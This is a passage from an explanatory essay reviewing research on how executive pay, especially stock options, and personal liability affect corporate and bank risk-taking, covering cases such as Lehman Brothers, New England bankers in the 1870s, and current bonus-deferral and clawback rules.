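The studies also measured risk differently. Hayes and colleagues looked at spending, borrowing and the volatility of the share price. Volatility depends partly on the wider market and on what a company discloses, neither of which its executives fully control. Carline and colleagues treated each company as a portfolio of industries, and estimated its risk from the share prices of other firms that operated in only one of those industries. On this measure, a company becomes safer when it moves into a steadier industry, whatever its own share price does. Someone who checked only the total R&D budget would have missed the change. But the measure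 can't detect an executive who takes bigger gambles within the same industry.

Measuring risk by industry does not settle every dispute either. Armstrong and Vashishtha used a similar method and linked vega only to market-wide risk, whereas Carline and colleagues found that company-specific risk also fell when vega fell.

The accounting change is also an imperfect experiment. Gormley and colleagues point out that companies had debated it for years and over a hundred began reporting the cost of options voluntarily as early as 2002. The rule then applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing companies that used many options with those that used few helps, but the two groups differ in other ways and might have diverged even without the rule.

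Carline and colleagues believe the new caution hurt shareholders, because the safer businesses had lower market values relative to their assets, a common sign of poorer growth prospects. If so, options had been encouraging worthwhile risks. This inference is uncertain, because an industry's average prospects don't show whether a particular company's project was a good one.

### When a chemical turns out to cause cancer

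Gormley and colleagues studied companies whose risk rose suddenly without any decision by their executives. Every few years, the US government's *Report on Carcinogens* lists chemicals that companies already use. Workers who handled a listed chemical may then sue, and regulators may restrict its use. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated that the typical liability was about 5% of a company's assets, and that a shock of this size would make financial distress 30 times as likely at the median exposed company. Listings in five separate years between 1985 and 2004 affected 143 companies in the sample. Gormley and colleagues compared these with 341 others in related industries.

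After a listing, the variance of the affected companies' share returns (the square of their volatility) rose by about 60%. Boards then cut the vega and delta of new pay awards. Chief executives also protected themselves by exercising over $1 million more in options than their counterparts at unaffected companies. So risk affects pay, as critics of the simple correlations suspected. Here more risk led to less option pay, so a correlation would understate the effect of options on risk-taking. Where fast-growing companies choose option pay because their prospects are risky, a correlation would overstate it.

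Boards couldn't quickly change the options that executives already held. Three years after a listing, those older holdings still accounted for almost half of the average executive's vega. Gormley and colleagues could therefore compare how executives who had different incentives when the crisis began responded to it. The increase in variance was 50% larger where vega had been one standard deviation higher. Executives with high vega reduced debt less, built up less cash and made smaller cuts to R&D. They were also less likely to buy unrelated businesses to spread the risk.

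Their options made these executives less eager to offset an outside danger that they had not sought. This result held after Gormley and colleagues allowed for age, time in the job and several other signs of an executive's attitude to risk, so it is less likely that the executives with high vega were simply bolder people. Shareholders may have benefited from the reluctance to diversify, because Gormley and Matsa had found that share prices tended to fall when affected companies announced diversifying acquisitions.

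A legal change produced a similar pattern. In the mid-1990s, court rulings in Delaware gave companies there more protection from takeovers, so their managers had less reason to please shareholders. Low (2009), as described in the 2022 review, found that risk at these companies then fell by 6% on average. Risk fell most where the chief executive had little vega, and companies responded by giving their executives more of it.

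The 2022 review covered 46 papers from leading accounting and finance journals and found mixed evidence, though it concluded that raising vega may cause managers to take more risk. The studies by Shue and Townsend and by Gormley and colleagues deserve more weight than most because they have comparison groups and use sources of variation that are easy to distinguish from a company's own plans. Both suggest a moderate increase in risk, but they don't show that executives with options usually take gambles that lose money on average.

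### More strikeouts than home runs

Sanders and Hambrick came closer to testing that in *Swinging for the Fences* (2007). They chose 950 companies at random from Standard & Poor's indices and measured the proportion of the chief executive's pay that came in options over three years, the company's investment in the fourth year, and its performance in the fifth. Companies that paid a larger proportion in options invested more and had more extreme results. Higher investment alone didn't explain the extreme results, so Sanders and Hambrick suspected that the executives were choosing projects that were less likely to succeed.

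BYU, the university where Sanders worked, published the figures. Where options made up at least half of the chief executive's pay, 10.1% of companies delivered big losses to shareholders and 6.8% delivered big gains, after allowing for factors such as size and the state of the industry. Measured by profits relative to assets, 6.9% of these companies had extreme losses and 3.9% had extreme gains. Where options made up no more than a fifth of pay, extreme gains for shareholders outnumbered extreme losses. Newser's *Stock Options Make for Risk-Happy CEOs*, a summary of a Reuters story, reports that only 2.5% of these chief executives led their companies to extreme losses.

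The pattern doesn't prove that the executives made bad bets, though it is what one would expect if they chased big gains and ignored losses. A company that loses $10 million on each of three bets and gains $30 million on each of two others has more losses than gains but is $30 million better off. To know whether option-heavy executives destroyed value, one would need the size of the gains and losses as well as their number.

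It is also uncertain whether the options caused the risk-taking. Sanders and Hambrick measured pay before performance, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but a board may grant options because it already plans a risky strategy. About 83% of the option-heavy companies had neither a big gain nor a big loss for shareholders, which suggests that most did not make reckless bets.

Chief executives who owned a lot of ordinary shares had less lopsided results. Sanders and Hambrick suggested replacing options with shares that executives can't sell until some time has passed or the company has met a goal. They had not tested shares with these restrictions, and a share that pays nothing until the company meets a goal restores some of the convexity they wanted to remove.

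### Caution returns as holdings grow

If options also make executives protective of what they have, the push towards risk should weaken as holdings grow. Billings and colleagues looked for this in 18,329 yearly observations of chief executives at S&P 1500 companies from 1993 to 2009. R&D spending rose with vega at first, leveled off at around the 60th percentile, and dipped slightly among executives with the highest vega.

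Billings and colleagues also found that a dollar of R&D led to more patents and higher later earnings as vega rose from a low level, but the gains shrank and eventually reversed as vega kept rising. They attribute the decline to a shift to safer research, on the principle that safer projects earn less. In support of this explanation, the pattern was mostly confined to executives with a lot of wealth in the company, and it didn't appear for spending on buildings and equipment, which is usually less risky than research.

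The evidence is weaker when each chief executive is compared only with themselves over time. The curve for R&D spending keeps about the same shape but is no longer statistically significant. There were only 4.4 observations per executive on average, so this may reflect a lack of data rather than the absence of an effect. At companies where vega had just jumped sharply, R&D relative to assets peaked in the year of the jump, and three years later was 23% below its level in the year before the jump. Caution could explain the decline, but so could a company growing out of its most inventive phase.

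Borrowing seems to follow a similar curve. The 2022 review cites Choi and colleagues (2021), who found that debt rose with vega up to a point, then fell as vega rose further. *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs*, in Chief Executive, covers research by Martin, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman. They found that new grants still encouraged some risk-taking in executives whose older options had become valuable, but less of it.

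Not everyone agrees that large holdings bring caution. Shen and Zhang (2013) studied a small group of companies that had sharply increased their R&D spending, and found that those whose executives had higher vega later had lower profits and poorer share returns. They concluded that these executives had spent too much on research. Billings and colleagues think the results differ because Shen and Zhang looked only at unusual bursts of spending. Both findings could be right if executives with many options are careful in ordinary years but occasionally spend too much.

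### Volatile companies and dead ones

Most of these studies measured volatility, debt, research spending, acquisitions or lines of business, and few measured whether the company failed. Debt is the measure most directly connected with failure, but Shue and Townsend found only a modest increase in it. One more percentage point would rarely decide whether a company with debts of a fifth of its value survives, though it could matter a great deal to a company already near its limit.

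Volatility is a poorer guide to the chance of failure. Suppose a company's shares have a volatility of 29%, and its chief executive adopts a strategy that has a 1% chance each year of wiping the company out. If the shares' ordinary ups and downs don't change, the standard deviation of possible yearly returns, including the wipe-out, rises only to about 30.5%. Slightly larger everyday swings in the share price could produce the same increase with no added danger of ruin. And in a year without a wipe-out, a researcher who calculates volatility from daily prices would still get 29%, unless investors had noticed the danger and reacted. We therefore can't tell from a rise from 29% to 30%, like the one Shue and Townsend estimated, how much more likely failure has become.

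The companies in these samples are also mostly large and established, so few fail in any given year. Some tests exclude failures by design. Billings and colleagues needed three further years of earnings from each company to calculate the return on research, so they couldn't include a company that collapsed within that time, however much risk its chief executive had taken.

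## Were bank executives ruined when their banks failed in 2008?

Studies of ordinary companies mostly lack failures to examine, but the financial crisis of 2008 provided some. Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, sold itself to its larger rival JPMorgan in March 2008 for a small fraction of what it had been worth a year earlier. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that September and set off a worldwide panic.

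Many commentators assumed that the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost their fortunes when their banks failed. James Cayne, chief executive of Bear Stearns until January 2008, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman, held shares that would have been worth $931 million at the peak price. He sold nearly three million of them for about 20 cents each on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

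Some argued that leaders who lost this much can't have been gambling for private gain and must have missed the danger. Floyd Norris concluded in the New York Times that Wall Street pay had not caused the crisis, and wrote that Fuld had never cashed in most of his stock and options. The law professor Joseph Grundfest thought bank executives had done what they "authentically believed would benefit their shareholders".

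### What the top five took out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked this account against the executives' regulatory filings. The paper covers the years 2000 to 2008 and the five executives named in each bank's 2007 pay disclosures. At Bear Stearns these were Cayne, Alan Greenberg, Samuel Molinaro, Alan Schwartz and Warren Spector. At Lehman they were Fuld, David Goldfarb, Joseph Gregory, Christopher O'Meara and Thomas Russo.

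Bebchuk and colleagues added up the executives' cash bonuses, the proceeds of their share sales (less anything they paid for shares) and the value of what they still held after the collapse. They left out salaries, which were small by comparison. They then compared the total with the value of the executives' holdings at the start of 2000. The bottom row of the table shows the difference.

| Millions of January 2009 dollars, rounded | Cayne | Other four at Bear Stearns | Fuld | Other four at Lehman |
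|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 239 | 62 | 102 |
| Net proceeds of share sales | 289 | 817 | 461 | 389 |
| Value left after the collapse | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 360 | 438 | 301 | 300 |
| Net result | +28 | +636 | +222 | +191 |

As a group, the Bear Stearns executives had a net gain of about $664 million, and the Lehman executives had a net gain of about $413 million. Shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. The executives' true gains may have been larger, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed bonuses as zero and valued three Lehman executives' starting stakes at later, higher prices. O'Meara was the only one of the ten executives with a net loss, and his figures were among the least complete.

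So Norris was wrong about how little Fuld had cashed in. But the common account is closer to the truth for Cayne, who sold 2.7 million shares before 2008 and still held 5.7 million when Bear Stearns collapsed. Leaving salary aside, he ended up only slightly richer than if he had sold everything at the start of 2000. Nearly all of the Bear Stearns gain went to the other four executives.

Every year, both executive teams took more money out of their shares than they put in. The banks made executives wait five years before selling most share awards, but long-serving executives had older awards that they could start selling each year. The bonuses also rewarded recent results. Both boards cited "record" earnings when they set bonuses for 2006, and neither bank had a clawback to recover the money once those earnings turned into losses.

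Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't see the collapse coming, since otherwise they would have sold everything they could in 2007. They argue that pay gave the executives a reason to improve short-term results even if this raised the chance of disaster at some unknown later date. They acknowledge that their figures don't show that this incentive changed any decision. In *Paid to Fail*, they add that the examiner appointed by Lehman's bankruptcy court described how its executives had deliberately taken greater risks and borrowed more. The examiner's description doesn't show why they did so.

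### The chief executives with the most at stake

Two banks are too few to show whether pay mattered across the industry. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 large American lenders and investment banks, comparing each chief executive's incentives at the end of 2006 with the bank's performance during the crisis. If banks did badly because their chief executives' interests were poorly aligned with shareholders', then banks whose chief executives had more wealth tied to the share price should have done better.

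Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better, and on some measures did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured alignment mainly by delta, in dollars. Where delta was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were 9.6 percentage points lower, and return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' funds, was 10.5 points lower. These estimates allow for the bank's size and past performance, among other things. Returns also tended to be lower where the chief executive owned a larger percentage of the bank, but most of these estimates were too imprecise to rely on. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that vega made returns worse, and the apparent link between large cash bonuses and returns disappeared once they allowed for other differences between banks.

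Fahlenbrach and Stulz also checked whether chief executives had sold or hedged their shares before the losses. More than three-quarters of the 80 executives they could follow reported selling none of the shares they already held, and they found no transactions that would have hedged the losses. The average loss on shares from the end of 2006 to the end of 2008 was $31.5 million, but the median was only $5.1 million, so losses like Fuld's were exceptional. They concluded that the chief executives had taken risks that looked good for shareholders but turned out badly.

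Bebchuk (2012), in *Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis*, cites a study by Cziraki which found that insiders at the banks most exposed to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) began selling more shares in mid-2006. This is compatible with the finding that chief executives sold little in 2007 and 2008, because Cziraki's study started earlier and covered insiders more generally. The increased selling suggests that some insiders sensed danger, but not that they expected a collapse.

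### Bhagat and Bolton's reply

Executives' losses in the crash are weak evidence of their earlier incentives if they had already taken out a lot of money. Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, illustrate this with a strategy that has six equally likely results each year. Five bring the bank $500 million and the sixth costs it $5 billion, so the bank loses about $417 million a year on average. Outside investors believe the bad result would cost only $1 billion, so they expect the strategy to earn $250 million a year on average. The share price therefore rises, and the chief executive can sell shares before the large loss occurs. The chance of avoiding that loss for three years is 58%.

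Bhagat and Bolton then examined 14 of the largest American financial firms. From 2000 to 2008, their chief executives together received $2,662 million from salary, bonuses and net share sales. The executives lost $2,013 million on their shares in 2008. Bhagat and Bolton read the $649 million difference as evidence that pay had encouraged excessive risk, because executives gained while long-term shareholders lost.

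The result depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 2002, the chief executives were only $52 million ahead, and counting from 2004 they were $412 million behind. Fuld also has a gain of $222 million in the table above but a loss of $311 million in Bhagat and Bolton's figures because the baselines differ. Bebchuk and colleagues subtracted what his holdings were worth in 2000, while Bhagat and Bolton subtracted what he lost in 2008, which included the value he had gained since 2000 from new shares and rising prices.

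The group total can also be misleading because it may set one person's sales against another's losses. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* lists different chief executives for 2000 and 2008 at 11 of the 14 firms. Stan O'Neal's stake in Merrill Lynch was worth $349 million at the end of 2006, according to Fahlenbrach and Stulz, but he isn't listed for either year, and the calculation records a loss of only $20 million at Merrill in 2008. At the three firms with the same chief executive in both years, it shows a gain of $377 million at Countrywide, a mortgage lender, and losses of $59 million at Bank of America and $311 million at Lehman.

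Bhagat and Bolton's comparison with smaller banks is more informative. At the median large firm, the chief executive's net share sales from 2000 to 2008 equaled 60% of the stake held at the start, compared with 4% at banks that took no money from the government's bailout program. Leaders of the largest firms therefore took more money out, although they may also have received more shares to sell. The published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2014), describes pay as "correlated with" excessive risk-taking, whereas the earlier paper said that pay led to it.

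### Incentives beforehand, results afterwards

Executives can make money over their careers and still lose money on the gamble that destroyed their bank. Suppose an executive starts with shares worth $50 million, sells $100 million of shares over several good years and holds another $100 million. A new strategy then destroys the bank. The executive is $50 million ahead overall, but $100 million worse off than if the bank had avoided the strategy.

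Whether Fuld gained from Lehman's risks depends on what he would have earned at a more cautious Lehman. Its share price might have been lower in 2005 and 2006, when he cashed out about $207 million from shares, but his remaining shares might have kept their value in 2008. Nobody has measured this, and Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives would have made much more if their firms had not collapsed.

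Losing a fortune also doesn't prove that an executive had good incentives. A person can lose a bet that was worth taking, and it may have been worth taking only because someone else would cover part of the loss. Stulz (2012), in *Executive Compensation: The $950 Million Dollar Question*, asks why Fuld would have kept about $950 million in Lehman shares and options if he knew the bank was taking excessive risks. His holdings are good evidence that he didn't expect Lehman to fail, but weaker evidence that he was running it prudently, because shares in an imprudent bank can still be worth keeping. He also may not have been free to sell everything. Bebchuk and colleagues could establish only that at least 4.6 million of his nearly 11 million shares had vested by January 2008.

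Stulz also warns that the crisis doesn't prove the risks were excessive when banks took them, because even very unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. Many banks lost money on mortgage securities that rating agencies, boards and regulators had considered extremely safe. Stulz suggests that more cautious executives might have bought even more of them. If so, better incentives would not have helped much, because the executives would still have had the wrong information.

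### When shareholders want the risk

The two sets of findings are consistent if shareholders stood to gain from dangerous strategies. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and owes $95 million to depositors and other lenders, leaving its shareholders with $5 million. A new strategy has a 90% chance of raising the assets to $103 million and a 10% chance of cutting them to $70 million. On average, it loses $0.3 million. But the shareholders would have $8 million if it worked and nothing if it failed, so the expected value of their stake rises to $7.2 million. The lenders, or the government if it covers the debts, lose $2.5 million on average.

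A chief executive with a large block of shares, no options and some wealth elsewhere has good reason to choose this strategy, even though the executive loses the whole block if it fails. The loss alone therefore does not show that the executive had good reason to be careful.

Risk-shifting means taking risks that benefit shareholders at creditors' expense, and banks are especially prone to it because they borrow so much. Lenders to an ordinary company would demand higher interest to cover the risk, but government-insured depositors have little reason to, and lenders to a very large bank may expect a rescue. *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) describes share-based pay at such firms as a "highly levered bet on the value of banks' assets". *Lucian Bebchuk's Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis* argues that poor results at banks whose executives' interests were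 well aligned with shareholders' are what one would expect if those executives neglected creditors.

Several other studies have found similar results. Fox (2010), in a Harvard Business Review column, describes work by Gropp and Köhler on banks whose largest shareholders were powerful enough to overrule managers. These banks earned more before the crisis, lost more during it and were more likely to need government help. Sudhakar Balachandran, Kogut and Harnal studied financial firms from 1995 to 2008 and found that pay in shares and options raised the probability of default, while cash bonuses lowered it. An executive who expects a bonus every year has a reason to keep the bank from failing.

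Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú tested the risk-shifting explanation most directly in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis*. If the explanation was right, a high delta should have been dangerous mainly at banks with a lot of debt. They studied 129 large financial firms and counted a bank as failed if it closed or if regulators had to arrange its sale, as they did for Bear Stearns. A higher delta in 2006 went with a significantly higher chance of failure at heavily indebted firms, but not at the others. Like Fahlenbrach and Stulz, they found no link with vega.

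The study can't prove that share ownership caused the failures, and Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú discuss other explanations. For example, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman propose that some banks were riskier to begin with and set their executives' pay accordingly.

Stulz distinguishes two kinds of excessive risk. Some risks are bad for shareholders, and better governance or pay contracts can reduce them. Others benefit shareholders but endanger the financial system, which calls for measures that make banks bear the cost of the harm they do to others. The evidence that bank executives took risks against shareholders' interests is weak. There is better evidence that they took risks that suited shareholders and endangered everyone else, though it comes mostly from correlations.

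If shareholders wanted the risk, giving executives more shares would not have made banks safer. Paying them partly in inside debt, which is money the bank owes its own executives, might have, because they would then share the creditors' losses. Bebchuk cites a study by Tung and Wang that found less risk-taking at banks whose chief executives held more inside debt. Fox reports that the law professor John Coffee saw a related problem in the reforms Congress was preparing in 2010, which would give shareholders more say over executives' pay.

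## Do leaders take fewer risks when they are personally liable for losses?

American law once made most bank shareholders liable for more than they had invested, to discourage dangerous banking. Under "double liability", if a bank failed, someone whose shares represented $100 paid into it could owe up to another $100 to help repay depositors and other creditors. By 1930 the federal government and 34 states required double liability, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*.

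Without the extra liability, Gamble A raised the owners' stake from $40 million to $60 million on average at the $100 million company with $60 million of debt. If the owners originally paid in $40 million and have double liability, they must give the creditors another $40 million when the gamble fails. Their average result falls to $40 million, so they no longer gain from the gamble. The manager with 1% of the shares, $1 million of other wealth and logarithmic utility accepted the gamble before but would now refuse it. Accepting would leave the manager with either $2.2 million or $0.6 million, which is worth a sure $1.15 million to them, while refusing would leave them with $1.4 million.

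The extra liability deters the manager only if creditors can reach the manager's other wealth. If the $1 million belonged to the manager's spouse and the law protected it, the manager could lose only the shares and would again accept the gamble. Changes in marriage law gave similar protection to bankers in nineteenth-century New England.

### Bankers and their wives' money

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies the region's national banks from 1867 to 1880. Their presidents received flat salaries, with no bonuses or options, but were often large shareholders. Where records of shareholdings survive, the average president owned 20% of the bank. The federal regulator pursued shareholders of failed banks, and courts canceled share sales by owners who had known that their bank was insolvent. Even so, the regulator collected only 41% of the $6.8 million it demanded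 in the 1870s, partly because some shareholders were insolvent themselves.

Traditionally, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable property when they married, and his creditors could seize it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed Married Women's Property Acts, which stopped creditors from seizing a wife's property to cover her husband's debts. The acts didn't protect assets that he transferred to her, and they applied only to new marriages. VoxEU's *Bankers liability and risk taking* gives the example of a banker and a bride who have $100 each, $75 of which the banker invests in his bank. If the bank failed, a couple married before the act could lose another $75 of their remaining $125, while a couple married after it could lose only the banker's remaining $25.

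Two presidents of the same age in the same state could therefore face different losses because one had married a few years later or had remarried after his wife died. About 45% of the presidents with protected wives had remarried, compared with 11% of the others. The 2018 working paper by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran compares presidents in the same county who were similar in age and had first married at a similar age. The last column of the table shows how banks differed when the law protected the president's wife.

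| Measure | Average bank | Difference if the wife's property was protected |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per $1 of capital, before the 1873 crash | $1.34 | +$0.08 |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 6% | +2.8 points |
| Mortgages, as a share of 1873 loans | 4% | +2.0 points |
| Profit from 1873 to 1878, as a share of 1873 capital | 26% | −4.9 points |
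| Change in deposits from 1873 to 1878 | +1% | about 13% lower |
| Change in lending from 1873 to 1878 | −10% | about 11% lower |

The protected presidents ran banks with more debt. Their banks had no more overdue loans than other banks, but wrote off fewer of them. Writing off a bad loan usually forced a bank to cut its dividend, so a president who renewed the loan instead could keep collecting dividends while the eventual loss grew.

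Rule-breaking mostly came to light after the crash. National banks could not lend one borrower more than 10% of their capital through certain kinds of personal loan. They also could not lend against real estate, though they could accept property as extra security for an existing loan. A mortgage on the books therefore meant that the bank had either disguised the original loan or needed more security because the loan had gone bad. The estimates for rule-breaking and write-offs are less certain than those for debt, profits and deposits. The published version also reports more fraudulent loans at these banks.

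Elijah Drew was a president of this kind. He started the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 with shares worth about $45,000, and his wife inherited $250,000 the following year. He made loans that turned out to depend on property speculation in Houston, and paid dividends against the examiner's advice. The bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew and recovered nothing. His wife had promised to help, but changed her mind when she learned how large the losses were.

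Some risks turned out well. Edwin McNeil, another protected president, lent mostly to one railroad, and the examiner said this lending broke the rules. The railroad survived the depression, and McNeil kept collecting large dividends.

Koudijs and colleagues found no sign in the timing of marriages that bankers who expected to take risks had delayed their weddings to gain protection. Banks that already had more debt were slightly more likely to appoint protected presidents, but the difference could be due to chance. When a bank replaced an unprotected president with a protected one, its debt tended to rise, by about half as much as the comparison between banks suggests. The best evidence that liability was the cause is that the differences in debt and losses were largest where the wife came from a relatively rich family. Creditors could also take the wife's money if the couple had married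 before the acts, so comparing presidents with rich wives helps separate the effect of protection from any boldness that comes with a wife's wealth.

These banks had no deposit insurance and were too small to expect a rescue, so their depositors had good reason to watch them. The presidents' own liability still had an effect, but it was moderate, and most of the banks with protected presidents survived.

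### Thousands of banks in the Great Depression

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) tested double liability on a larger scale, using about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. Six of the states, including New Jersey and Virginia, had ordinary limited liability. The study matched each with a neighboring double-liability state in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Federal Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently.

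Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble, which meant closing permanently or temporarily, selling themselves to another bank or having to raise emergency capital. They were 20% more likely to close and 69% more likely to be taken over, which was common for troubled banks at the time. The result held after Aldunate and colleagues allowed for how nationally regulated banks had done in each place. Those banks had double liability in every state, so the check helps rule out the possibility that the limited-liability states had weaker economies.

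Double liability raises money only after a bank has failed, so it must have kept banks open by changing how bankers or depositors behaved, rather than by giving banks a larger cushion against losses. In 1928 the limited-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than the double-liability banks. Their bankers may have made riskier loans, or taken bigger risks after the first losses. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money because they expected these banks to be reckless.

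Earlier studies had disagreed. Aldunate and colleagues cite work by Grossman, who found that limited-liability states had more bank failures in ordinary times but fewer during crises. The study by Aldunate and colleagues deserves more weight because it follows individual banks and matches them by size and place, whereas Grossman used state totals.

Politicians abandoned double liability soon after 1933. Many shareholders who had played no part in running a failed bank had received bills when they could least afford them, and the new deposit insurance seemed to make the system unnecessary. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Aldunate (2021) suggests that double liability worked mainly through managers and directors, who typically owned much of their bank's stock. Reviving it for a modern bank with millions of small shareholders might therefore do little.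 Current proposals aim instead to expose the people in charge to losses through their pay.

### Owing money to the boss

Inside debt, such as pensions and deferred pay that a company owes its executives, can expose them to losses if the company fails. In *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives*, Wei and Yermack (2011) examined how markets responded when companies disclosed these holdings in 2007. When a chief executive turned out to have a large pension or a lot of deferred pay, the company's bonds rose in price, its shares fell, and both became less volatile. Prices of insurance against the company's default moved in line with these changes.

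Investors seem to have expected a more cautious company, which is good for lenders and less good for shareholders. This explains the market reaction better than the news that the executive was expensive, because a bigger pension bill would not make the company's bonds more valuable or its shares less volatile. However, the study measures only what investors expected executives to do, so it does not show whether executives took fewer risks.

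An earlier version of the study, *Stockholder and Bondholder Reactions To Revelations of Large CEO Inside Debt Holdings* (Yermack and Wei, 2009), found that the combined value of shares and debt fell when firms disclosed these holdings. If investors were right, shareholders lost more from the executives' caution than lenders gained.

Inside debt also does less to discourage risk-taking if executives can protect it. Some deferred-pay plans let executives choose the investments that determine their payout. If they pick assets that should hold their value when the company is in trouble, they have less to fear from its failure.

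### Pay that companies can withhold or take back

When a company defers a bonus, it pays part of the award over several years and can reduce the unpaid part if the executive's decisions turn out badly. With a clawback, the company recovers money it has already paid the executive.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested bonuses and penalties on 206 loan officers from Indian banks. They randomly assigned the officers to different pay schemes and had them judge real past applications for small-business loans. Each set of six applications contained four repaid loans, one that had defaulted and one application that the lender had rejected. Compared with a mild bonus scheme, a scheme with larger bonuses for good loans and a penalty for bad ones made officers about 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted. It also raised the profit per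 approved loan by about 3% of the typical loan's size.

Penalties normally can't take an officer's earnings below zero. To imitate a clawback, Cole and colleagues gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, more than an hour's wages, which they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers seemed to examine applications more carefully, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. The 2018 paper on New England cites the experiment as evidence that more liability leads to safer loans. That claim is stronger than these results support.

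The delay had a clearer effect, and it was harmful. In some sessions the officers had to pay to see parts of an application. Under the scheme with penalties, officers who were paid immediately bought about 1.2 more parts than officers under the mild scheme. When Cole and colleagues delayed the payment by 90 days, officers bought about 0.5 fewer. They apparently valued a reward in three months less than an immediate one, so they put in less effort.

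The experiment tested deferral only partly, because the outcome of every loan was known from the start. A real bank delays a bonus so that hidden losses have time to appear. The experiment therefore measured the drawback of making people wait, but not the main benefit. The sums were also tiny compared with a bank executive's bonus, and nobody risked their job.

The UK has some of the most detailed rules on deferring bonuses, and it recently relaxed them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers from seven years to four, the same as for other staff whose decisions could seriously affect the bank's risks. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The rules became compulsory in January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK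 bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*.

Under these rates, a bank must defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, down from £600,000 under the old ones. It can pay this in yearly instalments of £117,000. A banker who earns the same bonus every year would have about £1.17 million still unpaid just after the latest award. Losing all of that would be serious for most people, but a banker with £50 million elsewhere might barely notice. Koudijs and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the New England marriages, arguing that leaders with ample private wealth should face larger losses.

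The Prudential Regulation Authority chose four years partly because its analysis found that fewer than half of the harmful results of risk-taking came to light within three years, but 70% did within four. More than a fifth emerged in the fourth year, when only the last instalment of the original bonus remains unpaid, and 30% emerged later. The regulator expects banks to freeze payments during an investigation, and lets them cut a person's later bonuses for an earlier failure. These measures work best on people who still work at the bank. Only a clawback can recover money from a banker who has left after being paid in full.

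European Union law is stricter in some respects. Under its Capital Requirements Directive, larger banks must generally defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who affect the bank's risks, or at least 60% if the bonus is very large. The deferral must last at least four years, or five for senior managers at the most important banks. Banks must be able to reduce or claw back the whole bonus.

American rules reach beyond banks but apply in fewer circumstances. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule from 2022, a listed company that corrects a significant error in its accounts must recover any bonus that its executives would not have earned on the correct figures. The rule covers the previous three years and applies even if the executives were not at fault. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also required regulators to restrict pay that encourages excessive risk at financial firms. They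 proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024, but had adopted none by the end of 2024. Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026) reports that companies' complaints that the 2022 rule is hard to apply came up in discussions before the SEC sent new pay disclosure rules for White House review that August.

Koudijs and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that most clawback proposals punish wrongdoing rather than risk-taking. Under the American rule, for example, an executive who openly stakes the company on gamble A, reports every figure correctly and loses can keep all past bonuses. Under double liability, the same executive would owe money for the creditors' losses, whatever caused them. Aldunate and colleagues expect deferral and clawbacks to make banks safer, but their evidence comes from a penalty that was larger and much harder to avoid. The modern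 rules also don't apply to a private startup outside finance, though its investors could write similar terms into its leaders' contracts.

### What caution costs

Personal liability also harms society if it makes leaders turn down good projects. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect in New England, using records of 912 manufacturers from 1870. Steam engines were a productive new technology, but they were expensive to install, so firms often needed credit to buy one. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam. The share of that capital controlled by protected presidents made no difference, so the bankers who took more risks don't seem to have financed more innovation.

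Steam power is only one kind of investment, and Koudijs and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Still, there is little sign that the extra risk helped local business. After the crash, the protected presidents' banks cut their lending more than other banks did, which probably hurt their borrowers.

A reform in South Korea had very different results. Until 2006, managers of a company that filed for bankruptcy had to resign, and a court-appointed trustee auctioned the company to new investors. The reform let managers stay in charge while they negotiated with creditors. Bankrupt companies replaced their managers in 95% of cases before the change and 12% afterwards, according to *Managers' Personal Bankruptcy Costs and Risk Taking* (Schoenherr, 2017).

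Schoenherr compared the riskiest fifth of companies, whose managers had most reason to care about bankruptcy law, with the safest fifth. After the reform, debt as a share of assets rose by about seven percentage points more at the risky companies, and investment by three and a half points more. They also spent more on research and obtained more patents. The managers wanted to borrow more because they feared failure less, not because loans had become cheaper, since interest rates rose for these companies relative to safe ones.

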